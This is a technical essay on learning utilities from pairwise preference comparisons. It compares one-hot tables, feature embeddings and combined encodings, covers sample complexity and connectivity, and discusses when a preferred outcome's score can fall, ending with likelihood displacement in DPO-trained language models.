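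Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five data sets, training on 100 to 1,000 pairs and predicting 20,000 others. The error rate was between 12% and 18%, and on three of the five it was significantly lower than that of a support-vector method, an older kind of kernel classifier. The abalone data are the most useful here because more than half of the outcomes were absent from training. The data cover 4,177 shellfish, and 1,000 training pairs can include at most 2,000 of them. The method still ordered 83% of the test pairs correctly. But they derived the preferences in these data sets from measured quantities such as house prices, not from people's judgments, and those quantities probably depend on the listed features more reliably than tastes do.

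Benavoli and Azzimonti give an example in which an invented person, Alice, compares home temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. Her utility has three peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing. The first data set has 19 comparisons, none of which includes 18 degrees. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1.5 degrees left it uncertain whether Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18, because its distribution for the difference in utility included both positive and negative values. With 40 comparisons, it put the probability that she prefers 20 at almost 1. Alice had still not compared 18 with 20 directly, but she may have compared 18 with other temperatures, since Benavoli and Azzimonti say only that this pair was missing. The 19-comparison case is therefore the clearer example of an unseen outcome, and the method's main merit there was that it remained uncertain.

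One can also describe the whole method as measuring similarity between comparisons. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) shows that Gaussian-process preference learning is equivalent to classifying pairs with a special kernel. The kernel is the covariance between two differences in utility:

k(a, b) − k(a, d) − k(c, b) + k(c, d)

for the comparisons "a over c" and "b over d". With the embedded dinners, "mushroom risotto over stew" and "beef risotto over soupy beef risotto" have a similarity of 0.4. Half of that is the gap of 0.2 that the first training step produced. With one-hot vectors, two comparisons have a similarity of 0 unless they share an outcome. Benavoli and Azzimonti mention another kernel on pairs that drops the assumption of a single utility, so it can also represent preference cycles.

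### What an encoding can express and what it favours

Embeddings can be as flexible as one-hot vectors. If the vectors of n outcomes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any table of n utilities, some weight vector reproduces it exactly. In one of Chu and Ghahramani's experiments, 201 medical documents each had 576 word features, which is enough to produce any ranking of the documents if their vectors are independent. Hidden representations in language models typically have thousands of coordinates, so they can often express any ranking of a few hundred answers.

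The encoding still affects how strongly regularisation penalises different utilities. Regularisation, of which weight decay is one form, usually adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. For the two risottos alone, giving both a utility of 1 on the embedding requires the weights (1, 1/3), which have a squared length of 1.11. Giving mushroom risotto 1 and beef risotto −1 requires (1, −3), with a squared length of 10. The penalty is therefore nine times as large for treating the two risottos as opposites as for treating them as equals. With one-hot vectors, the weights are (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the squared length is 2 either way.

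Both encodings can equally well represent someone who loves mushroom risotto and can't stand beef, but the embedding needs more evidence to do so. If the person judges both dishes often enough, the loss outweighs a fixed penalty and the two encodings give nearly the same utilities. If an unseen outcome's vector is independent of all the others, the comparisons don't constrain its utility, so the penalty alone determines the model's prediction.

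In a Gaussian process, the same preference appears as a prior. Rasmussen and Williams note that the mean prediction from ratings minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the function's size, as measured by the kernel. Plain gradient descent has a similar tendency without any explicit penalty, so the embedding still has an influence when a developer turns off regularisation. Razin and colleagues show that if some linear utility agrees with every comparison, the weights of a reward model with fixed representations end up pointing in the direction of the shortest weight vector that scores every winner at least 1 above its loser.

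### When there are fewer dimensions than outcomes

Because the zero point of utility is arbitrary, a linear model needs n − 1 dimensions to represent every possible set of utility differences among n outcomes. With fewer, it can't represent some utility functions, whatever weights it learns. Two dimensions are therefore too few once soupy beef risotto is added as the fourth dinner. Ordinary minus soupy beef risotto is (0.2, −0.2), which is a fifth of mushroom risotto minus stew. So the model must predict that anyone who prefers mushroom risotto to stew also prefers ordinary beef risotto to soupy, however many comparisons it learns from. This embedding allows 10 of the 24 possible orders of the four dinners.

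Other positions would allow 12, but no more. Bennett's *Determination of the Number of Independent Parameters of a Score Matrix* gives a rule for the largest number of rankings R that linear functions of d features can produce for s items:

R(s, d) = R(s − 1, d) + (s − 1) × R(s − 1, d − 1)

For four dinners in a plane, the number of linear orderings is 6 + 3 × 2 = 12. For ten dinners it is 90, out of more than 3.6 million possible orders. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, proves that this number is the same for any points in general position, a condition that excludes coincidences such as the parallel differences above.

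A different form of utility can allow more orders in the same space. In an ideal-point model, each person has their own point in the embedding and prefers outcomes nearer to it. *Permutations of point sets in R^d* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) includes a formula that gives up to 18 orders for four points in a plane. But the dinner vectors all have length 1, and among vectors of equal length, the one nearest to a person's point also has the largest inner product with it. The ideal-point model therefore gives the same 10 orders for the dinners as the linear model. The two models also give the same orders as each other in any other embedding that scales its vectors to a common length.

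These limits matter most when many people share one set of outcome vectors, as in recommender systems. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) studies systems that give each user and each item a vector and rank items by inner product. With one dimension, the only possible rankings are from most to least popular and the reverse. With d dimensions and n items, the number of different top-K lists is at most n raised to the smaller of K and 2d. For 1,000 films, two dimensions allow at most 10¹² of the roughly 10³⁰ possible top-ten lists.

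Ohsaka and Togashi found that models with few dimensions recommended popular items too often in experiments on films, songs and product reviews. They also found pairs of models with almost the same ranking accuracy, where one model recommended a much wider range of items than the other. A test of average accuracy can therefore miss people whose tastes an embedding has too few dimensions to represent.

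### How smooth is a utility?

All of these predictions rest on the assumption that outcomes with nearby vectors have similar utility. Rasmussen and Williams call the general version a basic similarity assumption, and they use the kernel to define "near". Preferences can violate this assumption, as when one ingredient makes a favourite dish dangerous for someone with an allergy. The assumption takes different forms in linear, radial and neural-network utilities.

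A linear utility changes at the same rate everywhere, so if a little more beef is better, a lot more is better still. A single comparison can therefore affect predictions across the whole space, but a linear utility can't represent a favourite amount. With temperature as the only feature, it could represent Alice only as always wanting hotter or always wanting colder. Adding the square of the temperature as a second feature would allow one peak, but not three.

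A radial kernel, which depends only on distance, instead assumes that nearby outcomes have similar utilities. With Alice's length-scale of 1.5 degrees, 18 degrees has a similarity of 0.80 to 19 degrees, 0.41 to 20 and 0.00002 to 25. The utility can therefore rise and fall several times across the range, but each comparison provides little information about distant temperatures. Predictions far from all the data return to the prior.

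The length-scale of the radial kernel sets how much a judgement about one outcome affects predictions about others with different features. As it shrinks towards 0, every outcome becomes dissimilar to every other, and the kernel turns into the one-hot kernel. As it grows very large, predictions from comparisons approach those of a linear utility, apart from an overall scale. Chu and Ghahramani choose the value that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. They also tried a separate length-scale for each feature, so that the model could learn to ignore irrelevant ones. With 700 training pairs and 13 features, this cut the error on Boston house prices from 12.9% to 10.4%. On a chemical data set with 100 pairs and 27 features, the error rose from 14.4% to 16.6%, although the difference is within the variation between trials.

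The squared exponential kernel is popular, but it makes utility functions extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams cite the objection that such smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes, and there is even less reason to expect it of human tastes. They also describe the Matérn kernels, which have a parameter that controls how rough the function can be.

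A neural network's measure of similarity can change during training. If its earlier layers are frozen, the network is a linear utility on the features those layers compute. At the other extreme, Benavoli and Azzimonti note that one can view a Gaussian process as a network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. A network of ordinary size with all its layers trained lies between these cases, because training changes both the features and the weights on them. Razin and colleagues explain that changing the features adds terms to the simple rule for how a comparison changes an unseen answer's score, and that these terms depend on the network's architecture and are harder to interpret. They trained all the layers in their experiments, and the results still matched what they expected from the simple rule.

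A network can also learn a steep change in utility between two nearby outcomes if fitting the comparisons requires one. Like a linear or radial utility, it must assign the same utility to two outcomes that have exactly the same vector.

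## How many comparisons does each encoding need?

Suppose a person never contradicts themselves, and we want their complete ranking of n outcomes without using any information about how similar the outcomes are. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings. Each comparison has two answers, so none is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rankings. No method can therefore guarantee the right ranking with fewer than log₂(n!) comparisons. For three dinners this is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6, so some people will have to make three comparisons.

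For 1,000 outcomes the lower bound is about 8,500 comparisons, and for 100,000 it is about 1.5 million. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, comes close to these bounds, needing at most 8,977 and 1.57 million comparisons. At ten seconds per comparison, the shorter list takes about 24 hours and the longer one about two years of full-time work. Kirchner's post gives smaller figures, 3,000 and 500,000, which are n log n with base-10 logarithms. Base 10 would be right if each comparison had ten possible answers.

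Sorting methods choose each question based on earlier answers. Random questions are far less efficient, because only a direct comparison can settle the order of two outcomes that are adjacent in the ranking. With 1,000 outcomes, 999 of the 499,500 pairs are adjacent. A random selection must include all but about 350 of the possible pairs to have a 50% chance of covering every adjacent one.

### Sorting outcomes with known positions

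An embedding can make most of these questions unnecessary. Suppose someone has a single favourite room temperature and prefers temperatures closer to it. If they prefer 18 degrees to 22, their favourite is below 20, so they must also prefer 21 to 23. We still don't know whether they prefer 17 to 19, because that depends on whether their favourite is below 18.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends this idea to d dimensions. It uses the ideal-point model, in which a person prefers the outcome nearer to their own point, so each answer shows which side of the boundary midway between two outcomes that point lies on. The method takes the outcomes in random order, compares each new one with the earlier ones, and skips any question whose answer follows from previous answers. As the answers confine the person's point to a smaller region, fewer boundaries cross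 that region, so fewer questions need to be asked.

Once k outcomes are ranked, placing the next one takes at most a × 2d/k questions on average, where a is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. With 20 dimensions and 1,000 outcomes already ranked, this bound is 0.04a. Inserting a new outcome into an ordinary sorted list of that length takes up to ten questions. Ranking all n outcomes takes on the order of d log n questions on average.

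For d = 20 and n = 100,000, the number of possible rankings is roughly n^(2d) / (2^d d!). Its base-2 logarithm is about 583, so at least that many questions are necessary, compared with 1.5 million for plain sorting. (The product d log₂ n is only 332, which is below this minimum, so "of order d log n" describes only how the number grows.) In simulations with 100 outcomes and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the corresponding lower bound. If the same held here, the person would answer fewer than 1,200 questions, which is a little over three hours' work.

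This saving requires that the positions be known in advance, that every answer be correct, and that distance from the person's point explain the whole ranking. The result is also an average over equally likely rankings. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the outcomes can require n − 1 questions, or 99,999 in this case. The method must also be free to choose its questions. If they are chosen at random, a 50% chance of finding the exact ranking requires asking about at least 97% of the five billion possible pairs. The embedding saves nothing if n is at most d + 1, because every ranking is then possible.

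Errors increase the number of answers needed. If wrong answers occur at random, the method can repeat each question and take the majority answer. For a 10% error rate, Jamieson and Nowak's theorem calls for 57 repetitions of each question to rank all 100,000 outcomes perfectly with 95% probability. The total would be between 33,000 and 67,000 answers if the number of distinct questions is between one and two times the lower bound. Repetition doesn't help if someone makes the same mistake every time. In that case, the person compares both outcomes in the question with various third outcomes, and the method takes a vote based on those answers, which usually gives an approximately correct ranking.

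Jamieson and Nowak tested this version on human judgements of the similarity between 100 sounds. With two-dimensional positions, it needed about 700 questions per ranking and got 31% of the pairs wrong. Most of that error came from the embedding, since ranking the sounds by their embedded positions got 23% wrong. Merge sort would have needed at most 573 questions, so the embedding didn't save any questions on a list this short. However, merge sort has no protection against mistakes.

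### Error rates with noisy answers

The noise in real answers varies widely between tasks. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, gave seven tasks to paid online workers. Workers were wrong 6% of the time when comparing the sizes of circles and 40% of the time when judging which paragraph had more spelling mistakes. Two tasks had no correct answers and were closer to preferences. Workers disagreed 44% of the time about advertising tag-lines and 31% of the time about the relevance of search results. Another group gave numerical answers, which the researchers converted into comparisons. The converted comparisons were noisier than direct ones in six of the seven tasks, and the numerical answers took longer in all seven.

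With answers like these, recovering an exact ranking is rarely realistic, so it is more useful to measure how far the fitted utilities are from the true ones. One measure is the squared error in the predicted difference in utility, averaged over the pairs that people compared. Shah and colleagues prove that this error is proportional to n/N for a one-hot table fitted to N comparisons, and that no method can improve on that rate in general.

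For a linear utility on d known features, the corresponding result appears in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

root-mean-square error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / N)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on N. The squared error is therefore proportional to d/N, and n doesn't appear. The two results follow the same rule, because a one-hot encoding is an embedding with n features.

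The proofs don't specify the constants, but standard large-sample theory gives a value of about 4 when the outcomes have nearly equal utility. The average squared error is then 4d/N for features and 4(n − 1)/N for a table. Reaching a typical error of 0.2, which would turn a true probability of 50% into an estimate of 55%, takes 100 comparisons per free number. That comes to 2,000 for 20 features, about 100,000 for a table of 1,000 outcomes, and about 10 million for a table of 100,000.

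These figures assume that the person's utility is linear in the features. If it isn't, part of the embedding's error never goes away, while the table's error keeps shrinking. For example, if the best linear utility on 20 features is typically wrong by 0.5, the table for 1,000 outcomes becomes more accurate than the embedding after about 16,000 comparisons, when each outcome has appeared in about 31 of them.

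Shah and colleagues show that asking people to choose the best of several outcomes changes only the constants in these rates, as long as the number of options stays small. Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of using complete rankings of several answers. One splits each ranking into pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences. The other fits each ranking as a whole, which gives the same rate but a smaller error in large samples.

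### Which pairs people compare

The average error over the compared pairs can be small even when the errors on other pairs are large. Suppose a person makes 9,900 comparisons among 100 outcomes of nearly equal utility. If the comparison graph is a chain, each of its 99 links gets 100 comparisons, and the standard error of the difference between neighbours is 0.2. These errors accumulate along the chain, so the standard error of the difference between its two ends is 2.0. If the person instead compares one central outcome with each of the others, the standard error between any two of the others is 0.28. If the person compares every pair twice, the standard error is 0.2 for all pairs.

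Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error across all n utilities is at best proportional to n²/N. Comparing all pairs achieves this rate, as does a star, which compares every other outcome with one central outcome. In a chain, the worst-case total grows at least as fast as n³/N. When online workers judged circles, ages and distances between cities, comparing all pairs gave the most accurate estimates and a chain the least accurate. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that these bounds assume the least favourable placement of outcomes in the graph and aren't sharp for every graph.

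An embedding doesn't remove this problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons, there are cases in which choosing the outcome with the highest fitted utility loses at least 0.1 in true utility on average. This can happen because an outcome that the comparisons barely cover may get a high fitted utility by chance. Their pessimistic rule corrects for this by lowering the fitted utility of such outcomes.

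### Measuring connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of how well a set of comparisons covers the outcomes of interest. Take any two utility functions f and g that the model can represent. Their connectivity measure is the smallest possible value of

(average squared disagreement between f and g about the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test outcomes)

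The functions f and g each assign a difference in utility to a pair, and their disagreement about the pair is the gap between those two differences. If the measure is close to 0, two utility functions can fit the comparisons almost equally well and still rank the test outcomes differently. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error, and this bound is inversely proportional to the measure.

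To calculate connectivity for a linear utility, we average the matrix (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over the compared pairs. With one-hot vectors, the result is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. Its smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the differences between them. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler value, is 0 only if the graph is disconnected. If all outcomes matter equally, connectivity is n times the Fiedler value. With features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the averaged matrix, after we transform the features to have unit variance and be uncorrelated across the test outcomes.

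For example, suppose that half of a person's comparisons are between mushroom risotto and stew, and half are between mushroom risotto and beef risotto, so they have never compared the soupy beef risotto with anything. For the four dinners, the one-hot encoding has a connectivity of 0, while the two-feature embedding from earlier has 1.57. If the person spread their comparisons evenly over all six pairs, both encodings would have 2.67. An embedding never has lower connectivity than a one-hot encoding on the same comparisons, because every linear utility on the embedding's features is also a possible table. But connectivity doesn't show whether the features fit the person's tastes.

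Accuracy also depends on the margins, which are the differences in utility between the test outcomes. A moderate error can reverse the order of two outcomes with similar utilities but not of two that are far apart. In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were large.

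They then tested both quantities on four public preference data sets. For each set, they fitted a linear reward model to 10,000 comparisons, using frozen representations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback comparisons labelled by another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
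| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gives higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF also concentrate on safety, whereas the test covers general instructions. UltraFeedback gives the best accuracy, with lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin.

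This fits the theory, but four data sets are few for testing an explanation with two factors, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data. The margins also come from the fitted models, while the theory is about the true utilities. Connectivity should equal 1 when the training and test pairs follow the same distribution, but for UltraFeedback it is 0.0009. The two sets of pairs may differ substantially even though they share a name. Sampling error probably contributes too, since the smallest eigenvalue is hard to estimate with 10,000 pairs and thousands of coordinates.

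### One number for every pair

The table of pairs described earlier, which can store preference cycles, is even finer than a one-hot encoding of outcomes. It has n(n − 1)/2 free numbers for n outcomes, so at 100 comparisons per free number, 1,000 outcomes would take about 50 million comparisons.

In an appendix to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) calculate the disadvantage of this freedom when a person's preferences contain no cycles. They consider n answers to one prompt, with the same number of human judgements for every pair. They assume that the probability of preferring one answer to another is ½ plus the first answer's utility minus the second's, which is a simpler rule than the Bradley-Terry model.

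The pair table estimates each probability only from judgements of that pair. The alternative estimates a utility for each of the n answers, using all n − 1 pairs that include that answer. Formenti and colleagues derive an upper bound on the largest error of each method, and the bound for the pair table is larger by a factor of order √n. With 100 answers and 100 judgements per pair, the 95% bounds are 25 percentage points for the pair table and 4 for the utilities.

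The ratio of actual errors is close to the ratio of upper bounds here, though the two needn't match in general. When the utilities are almost equal, the standard error for a single pair is 5 percentage points with the pair table and 0.7 with the utilities. The exact ratio of these errors is √(n/2), so the pair table needs n/2 times as many judgements for the same accuracy, or 50 times as many in this example.

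The result is different for someone with the ice-cream cycle described earlier. If they make each of its three choices 70% of the time, the best-fitting utilities are equal, so they predict 50% for every pair. This error of 20 percentage points remains however many answers the person gives. The pair table's standard error is below 20 percentage points after six answers per pair.

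## Can the two encodings be combined, and does a preferred outcome's score still rise?

An embedding needs fewer comparisons than a table, but a table can fit any tastes. A natural compromise gives each outcome both its shared features and a coordinate of its own. Mushroom risotto (A) is then (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), beef risotto (B) is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 1, 0) and stew (C) is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The weights on the first two coordinates describe general tastes, and the weight on each of the other three corrects the score of one dinner.

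If the person prefers A to C, one training step from 0 gives A a utility of 1, C a utility of −1 and B a utility of 0.1. Beef risotto gains as much utility as it did with the features alone. If the person later tries it and hates it, training can correct part of the error by adjusting beef risotto's own coordinate, so the new comparison changes the other dinners' utilities less.

Statisticians have studied this encoding as Bradley-Terry with covariates. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) analyses a version in which every item has an unrestricted correction. This version has more weights than outcomes, so different weights can give the same utilities. For example, we could raise the risotto weight by 1 and lower each dinner's correction by the value of its risotto feature, and no utility would change. The model therefore needs a rule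 for dividing utility between the feature weights and the corrections.

In *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024), the same three statisticians propose restricting the corrections. They do this because a free correction for every item adds noise when few items need one, but having no corrections makes the model wrong whenever the features miss something. They assume that most corrections are exactly 0 and penalise their absolute size, which pushes many of them to 0. If at most k of n items have a correction and there are d features, the utilities determine all the weights as long as 2k + d + 1 ≤ n. With 1,000 outcomes and 20 features, up to 489 outcomes can have corrections. They also give a statistical test of whether the features alone explain the comparisons.

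### How winning a comparison can lower a utility

Suppose a person reports that they prefer a to b. A learning method is monotone if adding this comparison never lowers the learned utility of a. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) show that monotonicity can fail even with a linear utility on two features.

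Let a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 0), with both weights starting at 0. The difference a − b is (−1, 0), so a step of size 1 changes the weights to (−0.5, 0). This lowers the utility of b to −1, but it also lowers the utility of a to −0.5, because the same weight scores both. A third outcome at (0, 1) stays at 0, so it now ranks above a, although the person has only expressed a preference for a.

In general, a step changes the utility of a by the step size times (1 − p) times (a·a − a·b). The utility falls when a·b exceeds the squared length of a, which requires b to be longer than a and to point in a similar direction. If b is twice as long as a, the utility of a falls when the angle between them is less than 60 degrees.

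The embedded dinners all have length 1, so a single step can't lower the preferred dinner's score, but refitting the model to several comparisons can. Suppose we fit the two feature weights with a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of their squares, first to "A over C" alone and then to both "A over C" and "A over B".

| Dinner | After A over C | After adding A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom risotto (A) | 1.06 | 0.99 |
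| Beef risotto (B) | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Beef stew (C) | −1.06 | −1.84 |

Mushroom risotto won both of its comparisons, but the second win lowered its estimated utility. The two risottos differ mainly in whether they contain beef, so the new comparison is mostly evidence that the person dislikes beef. That dislike also explains much of the earlier choice of mushroom risotto over stew, so a smaller weight on risotto is now enough to account for that choice.

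Because the zero point of utility is arbitrary, a fall in utility matters only relative to other outcomes. Mushroom risotto's lead over both other dinners grew. It fell only relative to outcomes such as a green salad, which has neither feature and stays at 0.

### Why a table is always monotone

A single training step on a one-hot table always raises the preferred outcome's score. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* that a complete refit does too, which is less obvious because the new comparison also affects how the old ones fit. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry model and variants in which people also report how strongly they prefer one outcome. It assumes a prior that treats the outcomes' utilities as independent.

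The 2025 study uses an analogy with heat, in which the comparison graph is a network of metal rods and the utilities are temperatures. A new preference for a over b pumps heat into a and out of b. Heat flows along the rods, and some leaks away at every outcome because of the penalty on large utilities. Pumping a unit of heat into a warms a at least as much as pumping it into b does, since heat from b has to travel to a and some leaks away before it arrives. The new preference therefore can't lower a's utility.

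Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove that in such a table the preferred outcome's lead over every other outcome grows or stays the same, which is more than monotonicity requires. In a table, mushroom risotto's score would not fall relative to the salad's.

### A similarity penalty and a condition on the vectors

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues look for a model that keeps this guarantee and can also score unseen outcomes. For ordinary comparisons, theirs minimises

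(λ/2)|w|² + ½ × sum over pairs of s_ab (u(a) − u(b))² − sum of log σ(u(winner) − u(loser))

The first term is the usual penalty on the weights, and the last is the Bradley-Terry loss. The new middle term penalizes differences in utility between similar outcomes, using a similarity s_ab ≥ 0 that the developer chooses for each pair. In matrix form it is ½ uᵀLu, where L is the Laplacian of a graph whose links are weighted by these similarities. It works much like an extra set of comparisons that all ended in ties.

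Even a one-hot table can generalise with this penalty. Setting the derivative for an unseen beef risotto to 0 gives

u(B) = (s_AB u(A) + s_BC u(C)) / (λ + s_AB + s_BC)

which is an average of its neighbours' utilities, pulled a little towards 0. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, λ = 0.1, and utilities of 1 for mushroom risotto and −1 for stew, beef risotto gets 0.13.

The main theorem guarantees monotonicity for any similarity graph if the vectors form a diffusion embedding. Let K be the matrix of inner products between outcome vectors. For every μ > 0, the inverse of K + μI must have no positive entries off its diagonal, and each of its rows must have a positive sum. The inner products then behave like heat spreading through a network with leaks, so the argument for the table also applies here. One-hot vectors qualify because their K is the identity matrix.

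The dinners' feature vectors don't meet this condition. In a heat network, two points that are both close to a third must also exchange some heat through it. For the dinners, this means the inner product of mushroom risotto and stew, A·C, must be at least (A·B)(B·C)/(B·B) = 0.48, but it is 0. The condition is sufficient for a model to be monotone, but not necessary. The one-dimensional vectors 1 and −1 fail it, yet a model with only those two outcomes is monotone.

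### Categories

The study's main example of a diffusion embedding one-hot encodes each outcome's category rather than the outcome itself. For example, all videos on a YouTube channel have a 1 in the same coordinate, so a new video inherits its channel's utility. This encoding can't distinguish two videos from the same channel, so the study adds a coordinate for each video, scaled by a number s.

Categories meet the theorem's condition. Two different members of the same category have an inner product of 1, and members of different categories have an inner product of 0. For a category with m members, every pair therefore has the entry −1/(μ′(m + μ′)) in the inverse of K + μI, where μ′ = μ + s², and each row adds up to 1/(m + μ′). These off-diagonal entries are negative and the row sums are positive, as the condition requires, so the theorem holds whatever the size of the individual coordinates.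 In the heat picture, each category is a separate network whose members are all equally connected.

The theorem doesn't extend to overlapping categories. Suppose we tag dinners as "risotto" and "beef", so that mushroom risotto is (1, 0), beef risotto is (1, 1) and stew is (0, 1). Either tag alone is harmless. But with both, once the person has compared mushroom risotto with stew, any further preference for mushroom over beef risotto lowers mushroom risotto's fitted utility, for the same reason as in the table above. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues use the same inner products in a counterexample, and they find another in which each of two category systems assigns every outcome to exactly one category. This limits where the theorem applies in practice, because real outcomes usually belong to several overlapping groups.

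Monotonicity is harder to achieve with measured quantities. With a single feature and no similarity penalty, a model is monotone only if all outcomes with positive feature values share one value and all those with negative feature values share another. A model that used only price or temperature would fail to meet this condition on almost any list of outcomes.

Adding an individual coordinate for each outcome to its features can keep a preferred outcome's score from falling. If we refit the three dinners with their features and individual coordinates of size 1, the second win raises mushroom risotto from 1.32 to 1.76 instead of lowering it. The study proves that for any embedding and any set of comparisons, shrinking the features enough relative to the individual coordinates restores monotonicity. But with smaller features, we also learn less about other outcomes from each preference.

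### The simulations

To find out how common the problem is, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues drew random embeddings of 2 to 15 outcomes in 1 to 15 dimensions. The embeddings were likely to guarantee monotonicity when there were many dimensions per outcome. They rarely did when outcomes far outnumbered dimensions, which is when an embedding saves the most comparisons. Adding individual coordinates made the guarantee much more common.

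One simulation compared the accuracy of three encodings (a table, features alone, and the two combined) on 25 outcomes with 500 comparisons. The true utilities were the sum of a part specific to each outcome and a part that depended on random features. With few features, the outcome-specific part dominated and the table did well, while features alone did well when there were many. The combined encoding had the lowest error, matching the better of the other two at each end. However, the simulation favored the combined model because it had the same form and settings as the process that generated the data, and real features would fit less well.

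In another simulation, 20 outcomes belonged to 10 categories, and knowing the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error. Here, too, the model matched the data. The category part and the individual part contributed equally to the variance of each utility, which limits how much can be learned about an unseen outcome from its category. Knowing the exact utility of one other outcome in the category would remove a quarter of the uncertainty about the unseen one, and knowing the utilities of very many would remove half.

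### Is a fall always a mistake?

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues argue that people can't trust a method that lowers an outcome's score when it wins a comparison. Someone who notices may want to withdraw a truthful answer, or may start answering tactically, as some voters do. This is a serious concern for a platform such as Tournesol, where contributors compare videos to decide which ones it should recommend more often. Contributors need to know that preferring a video can't lower its score.

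The argument is weaker for predicting one person's choices. Suppose the first coordinate counts the chillies in a dish, so a has one and b has two. Someone who prefers a to b may well dislike chilli, in which case a dish without any should overtake a. If the features and the prior are right, the fall in a's score is a correct inference, and a method that prevents it discards evidence.

The person might instead love exactly one chilli. A linear utility on the number of chillies can't represent that, but a combined encoding can. With individual coordinates of size s, the training step from earlier changes the utility of a by 0.5 × (s² − 1), so it falls if s is below 1 and rises if s is above 1. With a larger s, we attribute more of a preference to the dish itself and less to its ingredients. Monotonicity seems worth insisting on when people might game the system or when nobody trusts the features.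 Otherwise, we can weigh it against accuracy.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

The same failure is well documented in language models, where it can be more harmful. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains the language model itself as an implicit reward model of the kind described earlier, so an answer's score rises with its probability. The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores widens, and the gap can widen while both answers become less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, some other answer must then become more likely.

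Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and single-token answers, which rules out explanations that depend on long answers or conflicting training examples. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs, taken at the point in training where the drop was largest.

| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
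|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

A version of the two-feature example shows how this can happen. "No" is at (1, 0), "Never" is at (2, 0) and "Yes" is at (−1, 0), and all three start out equally likely. One training step on the preference "No over Never" lowers "No" from 33% to 23% and raises "Yes" to 63%. Real models have thousands of coordinates, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive a similar mechanism, in which the difference between two tokens with similar vectors can point away from the meaning they share. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to variants such as "yes".

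For longer answers, the similarity score uses the sum of the model's hidden representations along each answer. It is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. This has the same form as a·b − a·a, which is positive exactly when a single step lowers the preferred outcome's linear utility. The score identified the training examples that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not. In a test with safety data, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the examples with high scores prevented this more effectively than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answers.

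Bareilles and colleagues found that the preferred answer's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell in individual training steps on six Llama models. They prove that a weaker guarantee holds for DPO and many related methods. If training has reached a strict minimum of the loss, adding a comparison with a very small weight doesn't reduce the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. They consider a guarantee for the answer's own score highly unlikely in language models, because their sufficient condition has to hold across every possible response. A growing lead may be enough for a reward model that only ranks answers to the same prompt, but a model trained with DPO has to generate the answers, so their actual probabilities matter.

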